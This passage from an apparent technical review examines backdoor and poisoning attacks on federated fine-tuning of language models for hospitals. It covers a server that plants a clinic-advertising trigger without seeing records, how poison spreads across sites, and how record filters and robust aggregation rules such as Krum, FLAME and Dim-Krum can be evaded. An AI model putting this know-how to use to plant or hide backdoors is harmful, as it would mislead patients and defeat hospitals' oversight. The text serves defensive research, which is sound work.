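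The server plants the backdoor by fine-tuning the final model on a small set of examples, some with the trigger and some without. Zhu and colleagues first tested how much the source of these examples matters, using Llama-3.1-8B, four participants, one medical question set and 200 examples from each source. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, scored the answers from 0 to 10.

| Source of the examples | Attack success rate | Score on ordinary questions |
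|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | Not applicable | 7.69 |
| Invented by a language model | 93% | 4.67 |
| A different public medical dataset | 32% | 5.75 |
| The participants' own data | 95% | 7.47 |

The server could make the backdoor work with invented examples, which reached 93%, but it needed the participants' data to keep the backdoor hidden. Invented examples lowered the score on ordinary questions by three points, a drop that routine validation should detect, while the participants' own data lowered it by only 0.22. Zhu and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs text resembling the participants' records, but one model and one question set are weak evidence for such a general claim. A server with better invented examples, or with a public dataset closer to the hospitals' own data, might hide the backdoor just as well.

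The server in the full attack has no records, so it looks for traces of them in the updates. Training changes the model's first attention layer in directions that depend on the embeddings of the words in the training text. Let $S$ be the space that these directions span, $P_S$ the projection onto it, and $E(v)$ the embedding of a word $v$. The distance

$$d(v) = \lVert E(v) - P_S E(v) \rVert_2$$

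measures how much of the word's embedding lies outside that space. A small distance suggests that the word occurred in the participant's text. The server collects the most likely words, without their order, and asks a commercial language model to write plausible questions and answers around them. These are new texts on similar subjects, not copies of the records.

In the main experiments, four participants split 10,000 question-and-answer pairs equally. The three medical datasets contained reasoning questions, doctor–patient dialogues and translated consultations. Two other datasets covered mental health counselling and legal advice. None contained hospital notes. The results below are for full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, and GPT-4.1 wrote the examples.

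| Question set | Attack success rate | Honest model, ordinary questions | Poisoned model, ordinary questions | Poisoned model, triggered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical reasoning | 95% | 7.69 | 7.41 | 6.02 |
| Doctor–patient dialogues | 100% | 6.99 | 7.38 | 6.93 |
| Translated consultations | 100% | 7.20 | 7.14 | 5.72 |
| Counselling | 100% | 8.44 | 8.49 | 8.16 |
| Legal advice | 100% | 7.61 | 7.81 | 7.82 |

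A model without the backdoor would not be expected to name the advertised clinic, so these success rates do not share the baseline problem in *BadCLM*. The attack also succeeded 95% to 100% of the time on two other models, Mistral-7B and Command-R-7B, across the two medical datasets tested. Results for Qwen3-8B were less consistent. Under full fine-tuning, the attack succeeded on 100% of triggered reasoning questions, 85% of triggered dialogues and 75% of triggered counselling prompts.

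Differences between the sites' data gave little protection. When six participants were split evenly across the three medical sets, the success rate under full fine-tuning was 100% for Llama-3.1-8B and 85% for Qwen3-8B. Rewording the request for a clinic lowered the rate on the reasoning questions only from 95% to 92%, so the backdoor responds to a kind of request, not just one fixed phrase. This makes it more useful to an advertiser, but also easier to find if a tester thinks to ask the model to recommend a clinic.

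The server normally examined 20% of the updates. When it examined only 5%, the attack on the translated consultations succeeded 95% of the time under full fine-tuning and 90% with LoRA. At 2%, the rates were 85% and 64%. In a representative run, ordinary aggregation took nine minutes, and the attack added about 90 minutes of computing.

### How much weight these percentages can bear

Each test set had 100 questions, but Zhu and colleagues do not say how many carried the trigger. Almost all the published success rates are multiples of 2.5% after rounding, which suggests 40 triggered questions, though this may not hold for every experiment. If the backdoor worked on 38 of 40 questions, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 99%. If it worked on 95 of 100, the range would be 89% to 98%. The difference between 93% and 95% in the comparison of data sources could therefore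 easily be due to chance, but the gap between 32% and 95% is too large for that.

DeepSeek-V3 assigned the clean scores. In a second version of the experiments, it also wrote the poisoned examples, so it graded models trained on its own writing. This does not appear to have inflated the scores. On the reasoning questions, the model trained on DeepSeek-V3's examples scored 7.04, while the model trained on GPT-4.1's examples scored 7.41.

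More seriously, the judge may reward polished writing. On the doctor–patient dialogues, the poisoned model scored higher than the unpoisoned one. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training on examples written by a language model made the poisoned model's answers more fluent and better organised. Better style could hide a loss of medical accuracy, and no clinician rated the answers. Measures of similarity to the reference answers changed little, but they are a weak check because a good answer can differ greatly from the reference.

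The judge marked the poisoned model down for the advertisements. On the reasoning questions, its score for freedom from bias was 8.50 without the trigger and 4.65 with it. A reviewer who saw triggered answers would probably object to them too, so the attack stays hidden only if nobody tests that kind of request.

The LoRA experiments used unusually large adapters, with ranks of 512 and 1,024. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 1,024 has half as many parameters as the matrix. At rank 512, the adapters had about 400 million parameters, or about 5% of the model's total, while the Fed-MedLoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B had about 42 million. Zhu and colleagues chose high ranks because Llama-3.1-8B trained slowly and unstably at ranks of 256 or less. Fed-MedLoRA trained the same model well with much smaller adapters, so the difficulty may come from Zhu and colleagues' set-up.

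Smaller adapters are not a dependable safeguard. Zhu and colleagues tested adapter ranks from 16 to 256 on Qwen3-8B, and the attack succeeded on 84% to 100% of triggered questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, reducing the rank from 1,024 to 512 lowered the success rate on the reasoning questions from 93% to 75%. But the honest model's score also fell, from 7.46 to 5.93, so the smaller adapter had learned less overall.

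It is uncertain whether a server could recover useful words from a real hospital's update, and nobody has reported testing the attack at hospital scale. Each participant in the main experiments trained on only 20 question-and-answer pairs per round, or about 3,800 tokens, whereas a Taiwanese hospital trained on at least 100,000 notes before sending an update. With that much text, the directions in the update could fill the whole embedding space, and the distance $d(v)$ would no longer distinguish words that occurred in the notes from words that did not. However, the attack still succeeded on all triggered questions when participants trained on 64 pairs per round.

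### Defences tested against the dishonest server

Zhu and colleagues added noise to the participants' updates, which spread each update over nearly all possible directions and made the traces of individual words much harder to recover. The attack still succeeded on 100% of triggered questions with full fine-tuning and 95% with LoRA, presumably because the server could use generic medical examples instead. The noise also reduced the honest model's score from 7.69 to 3.69. Zhu and colleagues do not regard this as a practical test of differential privacy, because the noise was light and stronger noise disrupted training even more.

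Secure aggregation had almost no effect on the attack's success rate, which stayed between 98% and 100% with four or six participants. The server saw only their combined update, but this still revealed enough about their vocabulary for the attack to work. Standard secure aggregation also does not stop the server from changing the model after combining the updates.

The participants can examine the final model themselves. Zhu and colleagues measured how much the parameters in the first and last five layers had changed since the previous round. The server's fine-tuning produced a change 2.9 times the usual size on the reasoning questions and 2.4 times on the counselling data, so a simple size check would have flagged both models. The researchers do not report a false alarm rate, and they expect that a server aware of the check could keep its change small enough to pass.

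Further training on clean local data weakened the backdoor most. The attack's success rate on the reasoning questions fell from 95% to 80% after 20 steps, to 42% after 40 and to 8% after 100, which used 500 question-and-answer pairs in total. Zhu and colleagues think this backdoor fades because its trigger is an ordinary request rather than a rare word. They do not report clean performance after the extra training. A hospital that used this defence would also have its own version of the model, which would need separate validation.

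Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest server has easier options, such as editing the model directly or adding hidden instructions when the model is in use. Their experiment matters mainly because it showed that a server could change what the model told patients without ever seeing a record, while appearing to behave correctly throughout training.

### Evidence from federated medical images

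In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) trained a model that matches medical images to short text labels. Five simulated participants shared public images of bowel tissue, organs in CT scans, and kidney cells. Most of the study concerns small changes made to an image when the model is used, which can mislead a model even if nobody tampered with its training. In one experiment, the researchers poisoned the training to plant a backdoor.

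With federated averaging, the backdoor's success rate was 71% on the organ images, 99.9% on bowel tissue and 100% on kidney cells. But accuracy on clean images fell from 90% to 33%, from 85% to 19% and from 59% to 32% respectively, so these models would fail routine validation. The high success rates may also reflect a model that no longer classifies images properly more than a response to the trigger, because a model that gave the attacker's chosen answer for every image would also have a success rate of 100%.

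With FedProx instead of plain federated averaging, the result was more like a hidden backdoor. On bowel tissue, accuracy on clean images was about 76%, nearly the same as without poisoning, and the attack success rate was between 51% and 56%. The experiment is hard to assess further because Fime and colleagues do not describe the trigger, the share of poisoned images or the number of malicious participants. They tested their defences only against images altered at the time of use, not against the backdoor.

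These results do not transfer directly to clinical notes because the only text in the system is a set of class labels, and the participants trained a small classification layer while the image encoder stayed frozen. A text trigger also has to be something a person or program writes into a note, whereas an image trigger can be slight changes to many pixels. The experiment still confirms that poisoning by participants can survive averaging in a group of five, the size of a small hospital consortium.

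### Gaps in the medical evidence

A search of the preprint server arXiv, limited to papers from 2025 onwards, found no backdoor experiments on models trained on clinical notes with federated learning, but one search cannot rule out such work. The search did not cover entity recognition or relation extraction, the tasks in the Fed-MedLoRA experiments. Even for general text, *FedGraph* (2026), which proposes a defence for federated fine-tuning, describes the effect of backdoors in that setting as underexplored.

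The table compares the main experiments. An empty cell means the experiment did not have that feature, and the last column includes only defences against the poisoning itself.

| Experiment | Medical text | Federated training | Real separate hospitals | Defence tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Intensive-care notes | | | |
| Das and colleagues | Breast cancer notes and questions | | | |
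| Alber and colleagues | False medical articles in general training text | | | Checking answers against a knowledge graph |
| Zhu and colleagues | Public medical questions and answers | Four or six simulated participants | | Noise, secure aggregation, size check, further local training |
| Fime and colleagues | | Five simulated participants | | |

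## Checking each hospital's training records

None of the medical experiments above tested a filter that removes poisoned records before training. Researchers have built such filters for general text. Hospitals may need them because a coordinating server that screens updates can miss poison that has reached many honest hospitals.

### Why excluding hospitals is not enough

A server that screens updates compares them with one another and discards or down-weights the unusual ones. This works poorly if poisoned text reaches most of the hospitals, for example through a shared transcription service, because most updates then push the model towards the same backdoor and don't look unusual. Excluding a hospital also wastes clean data. If 2% of its notes are poisoned, the consortium loses 49 clean notes for every poisoned one.

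Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, describe the update from an affected participant as a mixture:

$$\Delta_k \approx (1-\lambda)\,\Delta_k^{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\Delta_k^{\text{bd}} + \varepsilon_k$$

The first part comes from learning the task and the second from learning the backdoor. The number $\lambda$ is the backdoor's share of the change, and $\varepsilon_k$ is noise. The backdoor parts point in nearly the same direction at every affected participant, so they add up in the average, while the noise partly cancels out.

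They tested this with ten simulated participants, all honest, who trained LoRA adapters on general-knowledge questions. When 2% of each participant's examples were poisoned, the attack success rate was above 70%, and from 6% it levelled off near 95%. Performance on clean inputs fell only slightly. An ordinary English adverb and rare strings of letters worked about equally well as triggers. Zhao, Hu and Liu suggest that distinctive formats in medical records could also serve as triggers, but did not test this.

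In the paper's experiments, two filters on updates, Krum and FreqFed, kept the attack success rate near zero as long as fewer than half of the participants had poisoned data, but both failed once affected participants were in the majority. These results are narrower than the paper's claim that existing defences are fundamentally ineffective against this threat. Even without a defence, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time when one participant in ten was affected, compared with more than 60% when four in ten were. The main reason to check records as well as updates is therefore that many hospitals may share a contaminated source.

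Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *ProtegoFed* when they spread the poisoned examples evenly. The backdoor began to appear when about 2% of examples were poisoned and was pronounced at about 10%. Hospitals should not use these percentages as limits, because the number of poisoned records can matter more than their share. Even in the largest training sets, of 5,000 examples, 2% was only 100 examples.

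### A filter that works at one site

*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) presents GraCeFul, a method that examines the gradient of each training example. The gradient describes how that example alone would change the model's parameters. Poisoned examples all train the model to give the same response, so their gradients tend to be similar.

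The method takes each example's gradient for the model's final layer and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a grid of numbers as a sum of smooth and rapidly varying patterns. It keeps the smoothest 1/64 of these patterns and compresses them to 32 numbers. It then splits the examples into two clusters and discards the smaller one, on the assumption that an attacker poisons only a small part of the data. Wu and colleagues found nearly 100% of the poisoned examples when all the data was in one place.

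*ProtegoFed* tested what happens when each participant runs GraCeFul alone. It divided WebQA, a set of 3,401 web search questions, equally among ten participants and poisoned 10% of each participant's examples.

| Model and trigger type | Poisoned examples found | Attack success rate, no filter | Attack success rate, GraCeFul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, inserted words | 49% | 99.8% | 86% |
| Llama, inserted sentence | 47% | 99% | 92% |
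| Vicuna, inserted words | 66% | 96% | 40% |
| Vicuna, inserted sentence | 79% | 91% | 22% |

The published F1 scores imply that only about 14% of the examples GraCeFul removed in the Llama tests were poisoned. If it had removed examples at random, 10% of them would have been poisoned.

Zhao and colleagues blame the small number of examples at each site, about 340 here. That cannot be the whole explanation, because GraCeFul found every poisoned example in a test on a different question set where each participant had only 200 examples. A hospital could not know in advance which result to expect on its own notes.

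### How ProtegoFed shares information between sites

ProtegoFed lets the participants compare their clusters without sharing records. It runs once, before training starts:

1. Each hospital computes a gradient for every record, using the starting model. It looks only at matrix $B$ of one LoRA adapter in the last layer, which has 16,384 numbers.
2. It applies the discrete cosine transform to each gradient.
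3. It compresses each result to two numbers and clusters the records. It tries two clustering methods and keeps the one that separates the records better. If neither separates them convincingly, it treats all the records as clean.
4. It averages the uncompressed results for its largest cluster and sends this average, the cluster's centre, to the server.
5. The server clusters the centres from all hospitals and averages those in the largest cluster. It sends this global centre back to every hospital.
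6. Each hospital adds the global centre to its own data, clusters again and keeps only the records in the same cluster as the global centre.

The last step can work even when most of a hospital's records are poisoned, because the global centre should still lie among the clean records. The paper's abstract mentions purifying poisoned data, but the method only removes records and does not repair them.

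The choice of matrix $B$ follows from how LoRA works. If $G$ is the gradient for the corrected weight matrix $W + BA$, the gradients for the two thin matrices are

$$g_B = G A^{\top}, \qquad g_A = B^{\top} G.$$

Training starts with $B$ set to zero, so $g_A$ is initially zero for every record and contains no information. In a test on WebQA, the filter found 100% of the poisoned examples using $B$ and 37% using $A$.

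The benefit of the frequency step is less clear. The transform preserves all distances and angles between records, and ProtegoFed, as published, keeps the complete result, so clustering the original gradients should work about equally well. GraCeFul, by contrast, discards most of the transform's result.

In the main tests, Zhao and colleagues used 25 participants, four general question sets and four kinds of trigger, with 10% of the examples poisoned. ProtegoFed found all the poisoned examples in 14 of the 16 tests and at least 92% in the other two. The attack success rate was usually above 90% without a defence, and ProtegoFed reduced it to zero in every test. When the data contained no poison, the filter reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

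The filter also removed clean examples. If $R$ is the share of poisoned examples found and $F$ is the F1 score, the share of removed examples that were really poisoned is

$$P = \frac{FR}{2R-F}.$$

On one question set, with very uneven amounts of poison, $R$ was 0.98 and $F$ was 0.68. By this formula, nearly half of the removed examples were clean.

Two features of these tests limit what hospitals can conclude from them. First, the uneven tests varied how much poison each participant had, not the style or subject of its text. A hospital with unusual patients might have clean records far from the global centre, and the filter could remove many of them. Second, every main attack added the same misleading sentence to the end of the answer. If a backdoor instead omitted one diagnosis from a list, the answers would still differ from one another, so the poisoned records might be less alike. When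 one trigger led to four different outputs, the filter found only 62% of the poisoned examples. But that attack barely worked even without a filter, so it is weak evidence that an attacker could evade the method.

A dishonest hospital can skip the filter. With 40% of participants malicious, ProtegoFed still found over 99% of the poisoned examples at the honest ones, but the attack succeeded about 40% of the time. Adding FreqFed, which filters updates, reduced this to zero. Checking records therefore helps against poisoned data at honest hospitals, while dishonest hospitals require checks on their updates. The two checks may also need different privacy arrangements, because the server must see each hospital's centre separately.

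A more recent method avoids comparing records with one another. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, measure how evenly each example's gradient spreads over its 16 strongest directions:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the strength of direction $j$ as a share of the total. The score is 0 if one direction has all the strength and 1 if all 16 are equal. Poisoned examples tended to score higher, and the filter found all of them in 16 tests with pooled data. The method could suit a small hospital, but it has not been tested in federated training. Its development team shares members with the teams behind GraCeFul and ProtegoFed, and all three used the same four question sets, so their results are not independent confirmation.

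### Filters that start from readability

In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Chen and Li (2026) look for unusual text instead of unusual gradients. Their three-stage filter runs at each participant before training.

The first stage calculates the Flesch Reading Ease score of each text:

$$206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

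A low score means the text is hard to read. The filter removes texts that score far below the local average, for example by more than two standard deviations. The second stage looks for unusually frequent words and randomly replaces or deletes some of them, or inserts other words, to disrupt possible triggers. The third stage removes texts with many unusually frequent word sequences, up to a default limit of 10% of the data.

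Chen and Li tested the filter on five sets of short texts, mostly reviews and social media posts, with ten participants, four of whom trained in each round. The table shows the attack success rate before and after all three stages. The paper describes the fifth set as food reviews but gives results for AG News, a collection of news articles.

| Dataset | Inserted words | Inserted sentence | Changed writing style |
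|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100% → 9% | 99% → 33% | 82% → 48% |
| Sentiment140 | 99.9% → 26% | 97% → 42% | 80% → 50% |
| Review | 91% → 10% | 100% → 9% | 79% → 40% |
| Yelp | 99% → 5% | 98% → 5% | 82% → 43% |
| AG News | 97% → 10% | 100% → 10% | 85% → 52% |

Accuracy on clean text fell by at most 1.1 percentage points. The filter was much weaker against changes of style, which affect a whole text without adding an odd word or phrase. Some of the remaining "successes" may be ordinary errors, but Chen and Li do not report the rate for a model without a backdoor, so it is unclear how many. On SST-2, the third stage alone worked better than all three stages together, reducing the success rate of the inserted sentence to 19% rather than 33%.

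Chen and Li assume that the attacker controls some participants, but the filter runs on the participants' own machines, so it can only help if a compromised participant still runs it. The filter is better suited to cases where the participants are honest and the poisoned data comes from outside.

### What these filters might do to clinical notes

Chen and Li mention healthcare as a possible use, but neither their experiments nor the gradient-based ones used clinical notes. What follows is therefore inferred from how the filters work.

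Readability scores would probably reflect a note's format more than poisoning. A medication list of 60 words without a full stop, averaging two syllables per word, would score about −23. A note written in four-word fragments, averaging 1.5 syllables per word, would score about 76. Both could be normal notes from the same ward. Abbreviations also add noise, because software may miscount their syllables.

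Changing frequent words is riskier. If the filter deleted "denies" from "denies chest pain", the note would record a symptom the patient did not have. In entity recognition, replacing words could also mean that the labels no longer match the text, and Chen and Li advise caution with such tasks.

The search for repeated phrases would find many templates and copied passages. An attacker could hide a trigger among them by using a common template heading. Doctors may also spread a trigger unknowingly when they copy old passages into new notes.

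Gradient-based filters do not depend on readability, but they could misclassify a small department's notes as poisoned. A few hundred notes from a transplant clinic might form their own cluster, and GraCeFul would discard it if it were the smaller of the two. A hospital could reduce this risk by filtering each type of note separately, but clustering can become unreliable with fewer notes in each group.

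### What false alarms cost

Suppose a hospital has 100,000 notes, of which 100 are poisoned. A filter finds 95% of the poisoned notes and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned notes | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean notes | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 4.5% of the flagged notes are poisoned. If a reviewer needs three minutes per note, checking them all takes about 105 hours, or more than an hour for each poisoned note found. The reviewer must also compare each note with its label, because a poisoned note may read normally and be wrong only in its attached diagnosis.

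Automatic removal avoids the review but loses 1,998 clean notes. These are a small share of all notes but may include a large share of the rare cases. Suppose 50 notes describe a rare disease. The hospital loses one if the filter flags them at the average rate, but 20 if their unusual wording makes it flag 40% of them. Losing those 20 would hardly change overall accuracy, so the hospital should count removals by diagnosis, department and language.

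A false alarm rate of 2% is not especially pessimistic. *GradSentry* reports how many examples each gradient-based filter removed from four unpoisoned question sets. Applying those rates to the 99,900 clean notes gives a rough estimate of how many each filter might wrongly remove.

| Filter | Clean examples wrongly removed | Equivalent number of notes |
|---|---|---|
| GradSentry, average | 2.8% | 2,800 |
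| GradSentry, worst question set | 10.6% | 10,600 |
| GraCeFul, average | 20.6% | 20,600 |
| GraCeFul, worst question set | 47.5% | 47,500 |

The readability filter's first stage would flag about the same share of clean notes as in the worked example. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean notes would score more than two standard deviations below the average.

### Checking where records and labels came from

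Knowing where a record came from can make a weak filter much more useful. Suppose all 100 poisoned notes in the example arrived in one import of 400 notes from an outside clinic. The filter would flag about 101 of those 400 notes, or 25%, compared with 2% elsewhere. A reviewer who started with that import would find the 95 flagged poisoned notes in about five hours instead of 105. The reviewer would also have good reason to set aside the whole import, including the five poisoned notes that the filter missed.

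Each hospital should store every note's origin with it: the author's account, the date, the software or template, and any import that brought it in. Copied passages should point back to the original note. The hospital can then limit how many training records come from one source.

Labels need a separate check because an attacker who wants a model to omit pulmonary embolism needs notes that contain the trigger but lack the diagnosis in their labels. If the attacker changes labels in the training file, comparing them with the hospital's coding system will reveal the changes. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes whenever the file changes, can show whether anyone has altered the file since export.

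If the attacker changes labels in the coding system, the file will still match the system, so the hospital has to look at the history of changes. Suppose each coder corrects about 100 notes a year. An account with 100 extra changes would have twice the usual number, and a reviewer could check whether the extra changes all removed the same diagnosis. This would not work if staff shared accounts or if the attacker spread the changes over many accounts.

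These checks also do little to catch false information that enters through normal care. In the scripted-appointment scenario that Abtahi and colleagues describe, the label matches what the patient said, and the record would pass a check of its origin because a real clinic wrote the note.

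## Filtering hospitals' updates at the coordinating server

A dishonest hospital can skip any check on its own records, so the coordinating server has to examine the updates it receives. Rules for doing this are called robust aggregation. Some limit how far one hospital can move the shared model, and others compare the updates and leave some out. Nearly all of these rules require the server to see each hospital's update separately, which conflicts with secure aggregation.

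### Limits on what one hospital can change

The simplest limit is norm clipping. The norm of an update is its overall size, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The server sets a maximum size $C$ and shrinks any larger update to fit:

$$\tilde{\Delta}_k = \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert_2}\right)$$

Clipping preserves the direction of an update, so it weakens a backdoor but does not remove it. If updates are clipped to a maximum norm of $C$ and eight hospitals have equal weight, one hospital can move the shared model by at most $C/8$ per round. If it pushes in the same direction for 20 rounds and nothing counteracts it, the total is $2.5C$. With 1,000 hospitals, the total over the same 20 rounds would be $0.02C$.

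The server can also add random noise to the combined model after each round:

$$\tilde{w}_{t+1} = w_{t+1} + z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise should disrupt the small, precise changes that a backdoor depends on. A larger $\sigma$ disrupts more of them but also damages what the model has learned from the honest hospitals. *How Robust Are Language Models against Backdoors in Federated Learning?* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2025) calls this method weak differential privacy when the noise is small, because a formal privacy guarantee usually requires much more noise.

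Two other rules work on one parameter at a time. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the hospitals' values, or the average of the middle two. The trimmed mean drops the $b$ lowest and $b$ highest values and averages the rest:

$$\text{TM}_b = \frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i=b+1}^{n-b} x_{(i)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of hospitals and $x_{(1)}, \dots, x_{(n)}$ are their values in ascending order.

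Suppose seven honest hospitals send changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.0 for one parameter, and a malicious hospital sends 8.0. The honest average is 1.0, but the malicious value raises the average of all eight to 1.875. Using the median or the trimmed mean instead almost eliminates this effect. The median is 1.0, and the trimmed mean, which drops the lowest and highest values (0.8 and 8.0), is 6.2/6, or about 1.03.

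The standard median and trimmed mean don't take into account how many records each hospital has, so a hospital gains nothing by exaggerating its record count. But Taipei Veterans General Hospital, with nearly half of the Taiwanese notes, would count no more than either of the other two hospitals.

### Rules that select updates

Krum gives each update a score based on its distance from its nearest neighbours:

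$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert_2^2$$

The set $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to hospital $i$'s, where $f$ is the number of attackers the server expects. Krum uses only the update with the lowest score, while Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores.

With eight hospitals and one expected attacker, Krum adds up the distances to five neighbours. In the example above, each hospital that sent 1.0 scores 0.06 and the malicious hospital scores about 241, so Krum returns 1.0.

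Krum's guarantee against $f$ attackers holds only with at least $2f+3$ participants. Four hospitals are therefore too few for even one attacker, while five are enough for one and eight are enough for two. The server can still run the calculation with four hospitals, but it compares each update with only one neighbour. An attacker would then need to stay close to only one honest hospital, rather than two in a group of five.

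The server also has to choose $f$ without knowing how many hospitals are dishonest. Yang and Imam (2025), in *Secure and Private Federated Learning*, point out that this number is often unknown. If a consortium of eight hospitals sets $f$ to 1 and two of them collude, the guarantee no longer applies.

FLAME combines selection with clipping and noise. It first compares the directions of the updates, using the cosine distance:

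$$c_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_j}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert_2 \, \lVert \Delta_j \rVert_2}$$

FLAME compares updates by direction, so two that point the same way have a distance of 0, whatever their size. It groups similar updates and keeps a group only if it contains more than half of the hospitals, which means at least five out of eight. It then clips the remaining updates to their median size, averages them and adds a little noise.

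### Hidden attackers and honest outliers

The malicious value of 8.0 is easy to filter because it is far from all the others. The table shows the same calculation for two harder cases. In one, the malicious hospital sends 1.2, the same as the highest value from an honest hospital. In the other, all eight hospitals are honest, but the eighth is a specialist centre whose unusual notes produce a change of 3.0. For clipping, the calculation treats this one parameter as the whole update.

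| Rule | Malicious 8.0 | Malicious 1.2 | Honest specialist 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.875 | 1.025 | 1.250 |
| Clip at 2.0, then average | 1.125 | 1.025 | 1.125 |
| Median | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.033 | 1.033 | 1.033 |
| Krum, one attacker expected | 1.000 | 1.100 | 1.000 |
| Multi-Krum, seven updates kept | 1.000 | 1.057 | 1.000 |

When the malicious hospital sends 1.2, Multi-Krum discards the honest update of 0.8, which has a score of 0.22, and keeps the attacker's, which has a score of only 0.13. The result is further from the honest average of 1.0 than the plain average would have been. The shift is small, but an attacker can make similar changes to many parameters and repeat them in every round.

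The first and last columns match for every rule except the plain average. The filters treat the specialist centre exactly like the attacker, so the shared model learns little or nothing from the centre's patients. The two cases look the same in the numbers, but the staff of a small consortium can at least ask a hospital why its update is unusual before they exclude it.

### Why a backdoor can pass a sound filter

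Krum and its successors come with proofs that attackers cannot derail training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Fed-FA*, prove a guarantee of this kind for their own filter:

$$\lVert \mathbb{E}[A] - g \rVert_2 \le \sin\alpha \, \lVert g \rVert_2$$

Here $A$ is the combined update, $g$ is the update expected from honest participants, and $\alpha$ is an angle below 90 degrees. If $\sin\alpha$ is 0.2, the combined update may differ on average from $g$ by up to a fifth of the length of $g$.

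The convergence proof guarantees that the model keeps improving on ordinary text, but the model could still respond to a backdoor trigger, because a backdoor hardly affects the model's handling of ordinary text. The proof also assumes that honest participants have similar data, which is rarely true of hospitals.

Zhang, Su and Sun (2022), in *Dim-Krum*, explain why backdoors in text models are especially hard to find. Suppose honest values of a parameter vary around their average with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the backdoor shifts the attacker's value by $\Delta$. The probability that the attacker's value is closer to the honest average than a randomly chosen honest value is

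$$P = 2\,\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A shift of three standard deviations gives a probability of about 3%. If differences between hospitals double $\sigma$, the same shift gives about 25%. With no shift at all, the probability is 50%.

In one study, backdoors produced large shifts in image models' updates relative to the variation among honest updates, but only small shifts in text models' updates. Across all the parameters of a text model, the backdoored update was closer to its neighbours than a typical honest update was. Only a small fraction of the parameters distinguished it from honest updates.

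### Filters designed for language models

Dim-Krum therefore measures the distance between two updates only on the parameters where they differ most:

$$d_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{l \in T_{ij}} \left| \Delta_{i,l} - \Delta_{j,l} \right|$$

The set $T_{ij}$ contains the $K$ parameters with the largest differences, normally 0.1% of the total, or 10,000 in a model with 10 million parameters. Dim-Krum also carries over most of each participant's score from earlier rounds and adds noise to the combined update. When the trigger was a sentence, removing the noise raised the attack success rate from 22% to 64%.

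Fed-FA uses all the parameters but gives more weight to those that affect the model's predictions most:

$$I_k = \sum_{l} H_l\,\delta_{k,l}^2$$

Here $\delta_{k,l}$ is the difference between participant $k$'s update and the average for parameter $l$. The weight $H_l$ measures how sharply the loss curves when that parameter changes. The server estimates $H_l$ from a few unlabelled texts that it labels at random, so it needs no patient records. Fed-FA adjusts the weights for word embeddings separately, because so few texts will miss most rare words.

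Dim-Krum and Fed-FA both keep just over half of the updates in every round, even if every hospital is honest, so a consortium of eight would lose three hospitals' updates each round. If the same specialist hospitals always had the highest scores, the model might never learn from them.

*FedGraph* looks for updates that are unusually similar. Participants who share a backdoor train towards the same goal, so their updates may resemble one another more than honest updates do. The method links two participants if the cosine similarity of their updates exceeds 0.8. It then measures each participant's number of links, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to the rest of the network. Finally, it clusters participants by these three measures and excludes everyone outside the majority cluster.

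In one published example, each of four malicious participants was linked to the other three, while the six honest participants had no links. A single attacker would also have had no links and would have looked honest. In a hospital consortium, the filter could also mistake honest hospitals for colluders, because two hospitals that share a record system and note templates might send similar updates.

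### How researchers tested the filters

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for backdoor attacks and defences, provides further evidence, but it tested filters on images and ran text attacks only against plain averaging. The table compares the designs of the five studies.

| Study | Data and models | Participants | Site differences | Attacks adapted to the filter |
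|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Su and Sun | Reviews and news; small networks | 10, usually one malicious | Random uneven split in one test | Yes, but only with trigger words |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | The same texts; small networks, and BERT in one test | 10, usually one malicious | Random uneven split in one test | Yes, including one aimed at Fed-FA |
| Kim and colleagues | Film reviews with BERT; Shakespeare with GPT-2 | 100, ten per round; 10% or 20% malicious | Not described | Partly; one attack avoids parameters that honest participants often change |
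| Dao and colleagues | Images | 100 or 3,550; 10% malicious | Random uneven split, or handwriting divided by writer | No; attackers did not know the rule |
| *FedGraph* | Instructions and film reviews; three models of about 7 billion parameters, with LoRA | 10, up to four malicious | Different mixes of short and long texts | No |

### Results for clipping, noise and medians

Norm clipping works well against a single greatly enlarged update. In Dao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, this attack succeeded 99% of the time with plain averaging and never with clipping. When attackers instead sent less conspicuous updates over many rounds, clipping lowered the success rate only from 58% to 49%.

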